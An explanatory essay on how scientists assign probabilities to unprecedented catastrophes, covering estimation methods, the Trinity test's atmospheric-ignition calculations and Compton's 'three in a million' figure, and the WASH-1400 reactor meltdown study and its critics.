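# When scientists publicly put numbers on small chances of global catastrophe

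## How scientists put a probability on an event that has never happened

Several times since the 1940s, scientists have told the public how likely it is that some event will cause a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills a large share of humanity. Some of these events are natural, like an asteroid impact. Others are things people were about to do: test the first atomic bomb, switch on a particle collider, alter a flu virus in a laboratory, or build more capable artificial intelligence. Their estimates have ranged from zero to more than one in ten. No such catastrophe had ever happened to humanity, so scientists could not estimate the probability by counting past cases.

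If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, neither a wet day nor a dry one will prove the forecast right. There is no "probability-ometer" to give the true value, as the statistician David Spiegelhalter writes in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*. But we can check the forecaster by collecting all the days given a 70% chance and counting how many were wet. No such check is possible when a physicist gives a one-in-a-million chance that an experiment will destroy the Earth. If the Earth survives, that fits one in a million, but it also fits zero, and it fits one in ten nearly as well. If the Earth does not survive, nobody remains to do the counting. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that experiments cannot verify apocalyptic predictions, "at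 least not more than once", and then reviews 67 published figures for 13 kinds of hazard. Researchers mostly produce such figures by one of five methods.

### Five routes to a number

When similar events have happened before, scientists can base a probability on how often they occurred. Geologists, for example, date past eruptions the size of Toba, the Sumatran supervolcano that erupted 74,000 years ago, to work out how often they happen. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites one estimate of once every 60,000 to 6 million years. The upper figure is a hundred times the lower one, even though these eruptions left plenty of rock behind as evidence.

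The most severe catastrophes have left no record, as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out at the start. So researchers often count smaller disasters, assume a mathematical curve for how frequency falls with size, and extend it to estimate how often the largest would occur. They have done this for solar flares, flu pandemics and deaths from bioterrorism. But they have no data on the largest events to check the curve against. Short records mislead too. Beard and colleagues imagine asteroids of a certain size striking at a rate of 0.004 a year. A
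 perfect record covering a century would then contain no strike about two times in three, and in those cases an estimate based only on strikes would be too low. Counting near misses as well gives a better estimate.

When an event has no precedent but the steps leading to it do, analysts estimate the probability of each step and multiply them. The engineer Martin Hellman estimated the chance of a nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability in such a chain must be the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened.

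Take three steps for a laboratory accident: a worker catches a virus, the infection gets past the laboratory's precautions, and the outbreak grows into a pandemic. An analyst gives each step one chance in a hundred. The product is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

If a catastrophe requires three steps and each is guessed to have a one in a hundred chance, multiplying the guesses gives one in a million. If each guess is ten times too low, the true answer is one in a thousand. If each is ten times too high, the true answer is one in a billion. A tenfold error per step is easy to make when data are thin, and over three steps it produces a thousandfold error in the answer.

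That is the worst case. When the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, they partly cancel, and typical errors of tenfold per step produce a typical error of about fiftyfold in the product. For this reason, Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying the ends of the ranges overstates the uncertainty. But an analyst who underestimates the first step probably underestimates the third too, and then the errors cancel very little. Beard and colleagues also point to two published estimates of the pandemic risk from flu experiments that used the same chain but differed by a factor of more than ten million. Engineers draw bigger versions of these chains, called fault trees, in which some failures must occur together and others are alternatives. Fault trees work poorly when a single cause can disable several parts at once.

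Sometimes the only evidence is a long run of trials in which nothing went wrong. Such a run cannot reveal the probability of disaster, but it can cap it. Let *p* be the chance of disaster in one trial. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. How large could *p* be before a clean run became surprising, if "surprising" means a chance below 5%? Set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and take logarithms:

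*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. After *n* trials without the event, the 95% upper bound on its chance per trial is about 3/*n*. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none develops liver failure, the bound is one in a thousand.

The rule is routine in drug safety and works for samples above about 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Seeing no cases does not show that there is no risk, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the harm, how many patients they studied and for how long.

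Showing that a chance is below one in a million takes about three million trials without the event, and nobody is going to run those with the planet at stake. Scientists therefore look for trials that have already happened naturally. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, in effect treat every year of human existence as a trial. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years, so the rule of three would cap the chance of natural extinction at about 1 in 67,000 a year. They use the same reasoning with different thresholds. They find that the rate is likely to be below 1 in 87,000 a year, because a higher rate would have given our ancestors less than a 10% chance of lasting this long. It is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, because a higher rate would have made that chance less than one in a million.

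The bound covers only dangers that those ancestors faced, so it excludes nuclear weapons and everything invented since. A long record of survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because only a species that survived can date its own fossils (an observer selection effect). In the simplest model by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, correcting for this changes the bound by less than a factor of two, because a high extinction rate would leave mostly young species alive, and ours is not young. The correction becomes large only if a species needs a long and almost fixed time to develop science, which they think is implausible.

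A physicist can also try to calculate whether the disaster is possible. Three Manhattan Project scientists did this to check the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the air. They concluded in 1946 that "energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, which means the fire would lose heat faster than it made it and go out. Such a calculation gives a safety margin, the ratio of losses to gains, and a verdict of "impossible" or "possible", but not a probability. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asked Hans Bethe, a leading figure at Los Alamos, through an intermediary, and Bethe thought the analysis allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities. A verdict of "impossible" also depends on the physics and the arithmetic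 being right. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) built this condition into a formula for argument failure, the chance that the reasoning is itself wrong.

The remaining method is to ask people, which researchers call elicitation when they do it in a set format. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) in the coming century at about one in six. In a 2008 survey, specialists in catastrophic risk put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19%. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of their sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, including every source on AI.

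Averaging many opinions removes errors only if the errors are independent, and people who attend the same conferences tend to make the same ones. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few of those who published a figure mentioned having had any. The experts also have no record of predicting extinctions that could be used to weight their opinions.

### Randomness and ignorance

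A probability can describe chance in the world (aleatoric uncertainty) or a gap in somebody's knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), and the number looks the same either way. Spiegelhalter uses a coin flip to show the first turning into the second. Before the coin lands, the chance of heads is a half. Once it has landed and he has peeked at it and covered it with his hand, everyone else in the room still answers "a half", though nothing random is left. Ignorance shrinks as people learn more. More data about a random process improves the estimate of the odds, but the variability stays, as *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) explains. The line between the two kinds depends on the model in use. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin in mid-air, which is arguably also a case of ignorance,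 since someone who knew its full physical state could predict the landing better than chance.

Real cases mix randomness with ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes a six-sided die with only three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because one face certainly has a star, and at most 4/6, because the three hidden faces might all have stars. Going by the visible faces alone, 1/3 is a reasonable estimate. The roll is random, but the hidden faces are fixed, and skill with dice won't reveal what is on them. Lohn argues that ignorance dominates in AI risk, and proposes that experts report "belief" and "plausibility", two measures of the evidence for and against, alongside or instead of a probability.

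The laws of nature either allow a collider to make a particle that would consume the Earth or they don't. Kent notes that if current theory is correct, the risk is exactly zero. A figure of one in a million therefore expresses how much someone doubts the theory, not how often colliders destroy planets. Someone better informed, or the same person a year later, may reasonably give a different number.

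### Bounds, years and totals

It is easy to mistake an upper bound for a best guess. If a drug trial has only 300 patients and no bad reactions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in a hundred on the risk. The bound is that high because the trial was small, and the drug may be harmless. Kent insists on the same distinction for colliders, but also offers a strict way to use a bound, which is to ask whether you would still go ahead if the true risk were equal to it. If not, the case for safety needs some argument besides the bound.

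A risk that sounds negligible per year, or per experiment, can also mislead people, because it can be close to certain over a long enough run. A constant yearly rate *μ* gives a total chance of 1 − e^(−*μt*) over *t* years. At one in a thousand a year, that is about 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

Professional physicists have misjudged how a small risk adds up over repeated runs of an experiment. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz argued in 1999 that running a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, for ten years had less than a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of destroying the Earth, or one in 50 million. They added that it was safe to run the machine for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year runs, and if each carried a risk equal to the bound, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be 63%. Kent pointed this out to them in January 2000.

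### Expected deaths

Multiplying the probability of an event by the number of people it would kill gives its expected deaths. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people is eight expected deaths. The measure allows a remote catastrophe to be compared with a routine accident. Kent applied it to the Brookhaven bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸. With six billion people then alive, the bound guaranteed only that expected deaths would not exceed 120, and Kent doubted that anyone would have authorised a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

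De Rújula, who led the safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd". It does feel strange, because most people shrug off a 2 × 10⁻⁸ risk to themselves, about an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, and the collider was by far most likely to kill no one. Kent defends it with two standard assumptions of risk analysis, that a gamble is at least as bad as its average outcome and that the loss of *N* lives is at least *N* times as bad as the loss of one. If both hold, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. Kent concedes that a full assessment would also count the experiment's benefits, which might justify the risk but could not make it negligible.

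Extinction is harder to assess, because expected deaths counts only people who are alive to be killed. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone. He thought the step from the second to the third was worse than the step from the first to the second, because survivors can rebuild, while extinction removes everyone who would have lived later. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested a version of this comparison on members of the British public, with 80% of people dead in the middle case. The step from no deaths to 80% kills four times as many people as the step from 80% to everyone, and most participants thought it was the worse of the two. Only 23% agreed with Parfit. In another group, who were told that survivors would go on to a very long and very good future, 77% did.

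Counting those later lives gives enormous totals. Kent supposed ten billion people at a time, living a century each, for the billion years the Earth has left. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, so the expected loss from a one-in-a-billion risk is 100 million lives instead of eight. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, assumed that humanity would last 1.6 million years and arrived at 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life, some 600 times less than Kent's total when that is also counted in years. The result therefore depends heavily on a guess about the distant future. Others reject the exercise. On some ethical theories, extinction is bad only because of the suffering it causes, and some critics argue that attention to hypothetical descendants comes at the expense of people already living through disasters.

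People also disagree about whether to multiply probability by stakes when the probability is small and the stakes are vast, since any large enough stake can then outweigh everything else. Most of the public does not seem to multiply. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to reach 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. The researchers then gave a different group of Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences, but this did not change how they ranked extinction against other problems.

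## The Trinity test: the odds of setting the atmosphere on fire

According to Kent, the explosion of an atomic bomb seems to have been the first experiment that scientists seriously suspected could destroy the world. They worried that its heat would start nuclear reactions in the air that would spread until the whole atmosphere had burned. The physicists made calculations, and a detailed report survives, but it contains no probability. Popular accounts often say that they put the chance at about three in a million and went ahead, but that number comes from a Sunday newspaper supplement of 1959, fourteen years after the test.

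### From Berkeley to the New Mexico desert

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss atomic bombs, which release energy by splitting heavy nuclei. They were already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, which would release far more by fusing light ones. Their idea was to explode an atomic bomb beside a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and let the heat ignite it. Edward Teller asked what the same heat would do to air. Two nitrogen nuclei might collide, turn into oxygen and carbon, and release a lot of energy. If that energy made nitrogen in the neighbouring air fuse too, the reaction would spread.

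Hans Bethe, who was there, told this story in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He recalled that J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the Los Alamos laboratory, "got quite excited" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory developing reactors to make plutonium, was on holiday by a lake in Michigan, so Oppenheimer took the train to see him. By Compton's later account, the two men decided that ruling out the danger would take further experiments (Wiescher and Langanke, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, 2024).

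Bethe, meanwhile, worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", though Compton never saw his calculations. Bethe had spotted unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, and in 1982 he said he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute". He thought Teller came round very quickly, and Oppenheimer did too once he was back from Michigan. (Nautilus puts the Michigan trip in July 1943, but Bethe, like Wiescher and Langanke, puts it in 1942.)

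A similar question came up in Germany the same year. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could be certain of controlling a chain reaction, and got no final answer. Speer wrote in his memoir, quoted by Inside Science, that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought that the earth he ruled might become a glowing star. Germany had no bomb because its scientists doubted that they could deliver one in time to affect the war, not because of this fear.

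At Los Alamos, Teller gave the air problem to Emil Konopinski, who worked through it in much more detail. Almost half a century later, Bethe insisted that the answer had been "absolutely clear" before the test. David Hawkins, the project's official historian, gave an earlier account in 1947, writing that energy losses exceeded gains "by a reasonable factor" however hot the air became. His account matters because the surviving detailed report dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the first bomb went off.

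That first explosion, the Trinity test, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Beforehand, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would destroy the whole world or only New Mexico, according to the historian James Hershberg in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*. Bethe said that Fermi didn't believe in the danger and was trying to relieve the tension.

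Some others were less relaxed. Emilio Segrè, a future Nobel laureate, had asked colleagues whether they were absolutely sure the atmosphere wouldn't ignite. They said they were, but he reflected that "they can always make a slip", and that physicists calculate everything "and then something happens that you never dreamed of". James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, had expected a quick flash. When white light filled the sky for seconds, he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

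### What the 1946 report calculated

In the Los Alamos report *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared how fast very hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation.

Nitrogen nuclei each carry seven positive charges, so they repel one another. To touch, two of them must collide with an energy of about 8.5 million electronvolts (MeV), an electronvolt being a tiny unit suited to single particles. Slower nuclei sometimes get through the barrier anyway, by quantum tunnelling, but this becomes very rare as the energy falls. When two nuclei do fuse, they can split into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus that fly apart with 17.7 MeV. The gain per second, for each nitrogen nucleus in the air, is therefore

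gain = ½ × *N* × ⟨σ*v*⟩ × 17.7 MeV.

Here *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume, and *v* is the speed at which two of them approach each other. The cross section, σ, is the effective size of the target one nucleus presents to the other. The angle brackets mean an average over all collisions at a given temperature. The factor of ½ appears because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

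The fragments share their energy with the surrounding nuclei, which pass some of it on to electrons. Electrons that swerve past a nucleus give off X-rays called bremsstrahlung, or braking radiation. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape, carrying away more energy than any other process.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller used the term "safety factor" for the ratio of the energy the air loses to the energy it gains. The air cools when this factor is above one. They found that it was always above one but dropped quickly as the air got hotter, reaching its lowest value of about 1.6 at a temperature just beyond 10 MeV (10 MeV is about 116 billion degrees, several thousand times hotter than the centre of the Sun). In their summary, they called this drop the only "disquieting" feature of the result.

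They got a safety factor as small as 1.6 because they chose assumptions that made the air as dangerous as they could. Nobody had measured the reaction cross section for two nitrogen nuclei, and they wrote that, given such uncertainties, "the policy should be adopted of exaggerating the dangers". So they assumed that two nuclei reacted every time they touched, which gave a cross section of about two barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). In experiments that fired neutrons and helium nuclei at nitrogen, the cross sections had peaked at about an eighth of a barn. In one version of the calculation, they kept the full two barns even for slow nuclei, ignoring the repulsion between them. They also assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV and that the fragments deposited all of it on the spot, instead of carrying some away into cold air.

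Igniting the atmosphere would also require heating a large volume of air to that temperature, because the fragments would escape from a small pocket before heating it. The report's calculation uses a ball of air 57 metres in radius. Heating it to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air. About one kilogram of plutonium fissioned in the Trinity bomb, roughly a millionth of the amount needed.

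The three calculated that even if somebody built such a bomb, the fire would go out within a few hundred metres, because X-rays escaping from a large enough volume of hot air would strike electrons on their way out and pick up extra energy from them. This is a form of Compton scattering, which Arthur Compton had discovered. The three added that even a fire of that size might be catastrophic for the whole world, because of the shock and the radioactivity.

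Because the gain is proportional to the cross section, a factor of 1.6 means that air at 10 MeV would sustain the reaction if nitrogen were more than 1.6 times as reactive as the three assumed. Calculating the odds of a disaster would require knowing how likely that was, and how likely a bomb was to heat enough air to 10 MeV. They gave no number for either. Kent searched the report for a risk estimate, or for any result from which one could be derived, and found neither.

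"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" expresses doubt in words rather than numbers. Near the end, it mentions the "distant probability" that the air might burn in some less simple way than the one analysed. Its last paragraph calls it "unreasonable to expect" that the nitrogen reaction could spread, but adds that further work is "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and good experimental data are lacking.

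The public heard nothing like this. In the same year the US Navy was preparing to explode a bomb underwater at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and some people feared what it would do to the sea. The commander, Admiral William Blandy, assured them in a speech that the bomb "will not start a chain-reaction in the water", would not blow a hole in the sea floor and would not destroy gravity, as Wiescher recounts in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*. The physicist Percy Bridgman had written to Bethe about the same test that March. He mainly feared that the public might turn against science altogether if it later learned that scientists had taken even a slight risk of a disaster on this scale on the basis of a weak argument.

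### Three in a million

The number reached the public through Pearl Buck, a novelist and Nobel laureate in literature, who described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly* in 1959. In Buck's account, Compton said he would not go ahead with the project if calculation showed that the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than "approximately three in one million". She continues, "Calculation proved the figures slightly less -- and the project continued."

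So three in a million was Compton's limit, and the calculated risk was some unstated figure just below it. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a calculation about nitrogen nuclei had come out just under a limit chosen on other grounds. Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have given such a figure.

It is still unclear whether Compton said it. Kent thinks he probably did, since he had every reason to correct Buck if she had got it wrong, but never did so in print in the roughly three years before his death in March 1962. In the 1970s Bethe wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Replying to Kent in 2000, he suggested instead that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and said that it was "far, far too large". Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic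 Quest*, almost word for word.

If Compton did mean it, three in a million was about the largest risk to everyone alive that he would accept for the sake of the bomb. That is about 7,000 expected deaths in a 1945 world population of about 2.3 billion, fewer than died in the war each day. He also told Buck that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any risk. Readers in 1959 don't seem to have minded, and Kent knows of no controversy that followed. They couldn't have checked the figure against LA-602, which was still secret.

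In November 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois, revived the story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He presented the limit as an estimate, writing that the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been slightly less than three in a million. Bethe replied in the same journal that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

Dudley conceded some points and raised new ones, including a reaction between ordinary hydrogen nuclei in the ocean. The *Bulletin*'s editor ended the exchange by noting that this reaction needs temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun.

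The figure has kept changing. Horgan's article gives the odds as slightly less than "one in three million", about a ninth of Buck's figure. Hershberg says "3 in 10 million", a tenth of Buck's figure, and adds that the scientists decided these odds were acceptable. Nobody had done a new calculation in between. Three in a million is easy to misremember, and there was no original calculation to check it against. The physicist Max Tegmark has adapted the idea for the debate about AI, using "Compton constant" to mean the probability that people will lose control of a very powerful system.

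### Was it impossible?

Bethe's wording grew firmer over the years. Soon after the war he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported, and by 1976 he was calling it impossible. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945, three and a half months after the test, that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risk had been greater at Trinity because the physicists had then relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so it suited him to make the earlier risk look like the larger one. Still, he had helped do the calculation, and he did not think the risk at Trinity had been zero.

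The nuclear physicists Wiescher and Langanke side with Teller. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in their view ignition "could not be deemed impossible" before the test. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee later built an accelerator to measure this, which began operating in 1952. For security reasons, nobody directly told Alexander Zucker, the young physicist in charge, why the government wanted the data. Zucker and others found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed in their crude estimate, which they had meant to err on the high side.

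Trinity's safety did not depend on that guess alone. The missing data concern how air would behave at 10 MeV, and the bomb could not have heated nearly enough air to that temperature. Wiescher and Langanke note that a nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million degrees, while the factor of 1.6 applies at more than 100 billion degrees. At a few million degrees, nitrogen nuclei hardly ever overcome their mutual repulsion. Physicists already understood this well in 1945.

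The physicists who designed the bomb did not know how big the explosion would be. According to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, their private guesses ranged from zero to Teller's 45 kilotons of TNT, with Oppenheimer at 0.3 and Bethe at 8. The bomb produced about 20 kilotons. Even Teller's guess was only about twice that, and igniting the air would have taken a million times more.

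Dudley's article led the US government to ask for a new calculation. Roger Batzel, director of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, reported the result in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (1975). By then physicists had measured the nitrogen cross section near 8.6 MeV and found that it fell off at lower energies as tunnelling theory predicts. Livermore's staff instead assumed values that made the air far more reactive than it is. Above the barrier they used a cross section five times the geometric size of the nuclei, and they kept it at one barn down to energies where the real value is practically zero. Even with these assumptions, they calculated that the reactions set off in the air by a 375-megaton bomb would soon die out, adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy.

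They did the same for the sea, assuming more than 100 times its real concentration of deuterium and a 500-megaton bomb. The water added 0.006%. Batzel concluded that ignition was "completely impossible". Two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, later calculated that burning an ocean would take twenty times the deuterium of a real one and an explosion of 20 million megatons.

None of the more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945 has ignited the atmosphere either. A bomb of a given size and design either can ignite the air or can't, and before the Trinity test the uncertainty was almost entirely ignorance about which was true. One explosion therefore came close to settling the question for all similar bombs. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton Tsar Bomba of 1961, the largest ever exploded, did the same for far bigger ones. Applied to the full record, the rule of three would give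 an upper bound of about 1 in 700 per explosion, which is too high to be reassuring, because it treats each explosion as an independent trial.

Bethe's "impossible" was therefore justified for the bomb they tested, provided that nobody had made a serious mistake. Segrè worried that somebody had. A safety factor measures how far the answer is from danger if the reasoning is right, not how likely the reasoning is to be wrong. Michael Wiescher put it more mildly in Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024), saying that people at the time "just did not know how reliable their models and assumptions were", though in hindsight the models were pretty good. He also said that the physicists had overlooked a reaction in which neutrons from the bombs turned some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction could not set the air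 on fire, but it is the sort of oversight that Segrè had in mind.

Nine years after Trinity, American bomb designers overlooked an important reaction. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. The designers expected about six megatons and got 15, according to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The designers had counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and had expected the lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons in the explosion also broke up the lithium-7, which made more tritium and a much bigger blast. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

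Bravo is good evidence that able physicists, working in the same field and partly in the same laboratory, could leave out a reaction that dominated the result, but weaker evidence that they could have been wrong about the air. Although the omitted reaction made the explosion two and a half times as large as planned, Bravo's 15 megatons were less than a thousandth of the energy needed to heat that 57-metre ball of air to 10 MeV. Batzel's letter also includes an argument that doesn't depend on having listed every reaction. Even if nitrogen were many times as reactive as a mixture of deuterium and tritium, the most reactive nuclear fuel known, the air would still lose energy faster than it gained it at any plausible temperature.

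## Reactor meltdowns and Space Shuttle losses: small odds that events later tested

Experts gave very small odds for a reactor meltdown and the loss of a Space Shuttle when they had little or no record to go on. Neither is a global catastrophe, but the experts used the same methods that others have applied to global catastrophes. Both events then happened more than once, so readers can compare the odds with what happened.

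### Building a meltdown out of parts

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked experts for the chance of a reactor accident that might kill 3,400 people. They estimated around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The commission admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

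In 1972 it tried to do better. The commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, and it wanted evidence to put before Congress, which had to decide whether to extend a law limiting the industry's liability for accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years. Their report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), is often known by its number, WASH-1400. (The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had taken over the older body's safety work that January.)

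American reactors of the kind Rasmussen studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record showed only that a reactor's chance of a meltdown was probably below about 1 in 67 a year. To justify a lower figure, his team had to calculate the odds from the smaller failures that could combine to cause a meltdown. They drew event trees, which begin with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and fork at each safety system according to whether it works. Some of the paths end in a melted core. To find the odds at each fork, they drew fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to the pumps, valves and human mistakes that could cause it. The team had data on how often such parts fail, though much of it came from outside the nuclear industry.

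Suppose that either of two pumps can cool the core, and that each fails to start one time in 100. Cooling fails only if both pumps do, so the chance is 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000. Now suppose that both pumps run off one electrical supply, which fails one time in 1,000. Cooling fails if the supply does or if both pumps do, and the chance is about

1/1,000 + 1/10,000 ≈ 1/900.

An analyst who forgot the shared supply would make the system look eleven times safer than it is. Engineers call a shared weakness like this a common-cause failure, and most of the technical argument over WASH-1400 was about whether the team had found enough of them. The team knew the method had a poor reputation, and admitted in the main report that it had generally produced failure rates "so small as to contradict common experience".

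Adding up all the paths to a meltdown gave a chance of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, with a stated uncertainty of a factor of five either way. For the 100 reactors that the US expected to have by 1980, that meant one meltdown every 200 years on average. Most meltdowns would kill nobody. To estimate the odds of a deadly one, the team combined the size of the radioactive release with the weather and the number of people downwind. For all 100 reactors together, they put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million a year. The executive summary gave the same odds for a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American population centre.

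The meteor comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident, which reached at most 3,300 in the study. Resources' *A Note on the Rasmussen Report* works through a worst case in which radiation also causes 48,000 cancers over the following decades. A large release had a 5 in a million chance per reactor-year, and weather that would carry it over a large population had a 1 in 1,000 chance, so the worst case had a 5 in a billion chance per reactor-year. That is about 0.0002 expected deaths per reactor-year. Reactors would therefore still have looked safe on average with the cancers included, but an accident with 48,000 later victims is harder to equate with a meteor that kills 1,000 people.

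### What the reviewers found

The summary said the team was unlikely to have overlooked any accident that would significantly change the overall risk. Seven months before it came out, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to some cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire knocked out safety systems that were supposed to back one another up, because the builders had broken the rules on keeping the systems' cables apart. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves and the only pump still supplying water was too small and meant for another purpose, but they repaired the valves in time.

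Criticism of the study continued until 1977, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a panel of seven, including past critics and defenders, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, noted that nobody reading WASH-1400 would have identified fire as an important cause of accidents. Rasmussen's team had added an analysis of the Browns Ferry fire in an appendix, putting the chance that such a fire would melt the core at 1 in 300. But they had treated the failure of the last four valves as chance, when the valves had run out of compressed air. The panel remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

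The panel's harshest words were for a calculation about control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core. The team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, the chance for all three was 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred took the neighbours with it, the chance was 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. The team had no way to choose between these figures, so they multiplied them and took the square root:

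√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

"The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," the panel wrote. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, some 500 times higher. The lower figure hardly belonged in the average, since nobody believed the rods were fully independent. In Germany, a test of an American-designed reactor had found its whole emergency shutdown system not working. From that one failure in 659 reactor-years, the commission's own staff had calculated a failure rate four to five times the one in WASH-1400.

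Even so, Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether one in 20,000 was too high or too low, because some of the study's errors had exaggerated the risk. For example, it gave almost no credit to operators who improvise, although improvisation had saved Browns Ferry. The panel was certain, however, that a factor of five understated the uncertainty, and Lewis told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a response from the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the study's figures were at most four times too optimistic and were probably too pessimistic.

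The panel praised the trees themselves and wanted the commission to use them more. They were useful for showing which accidents mattered most, even where the absolute odds were doubtful. They had already revealed a dangerous arrangement of valves in some reactors, which the owners had dealt with. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone had shown.

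The panel found that the executive summary described the report poorly and was written to soothe the public. The commission had helped spread the summary's message in 1975, when it said in a press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. On 18 January 1979 the commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement withdrawing "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary. The commission also said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable.

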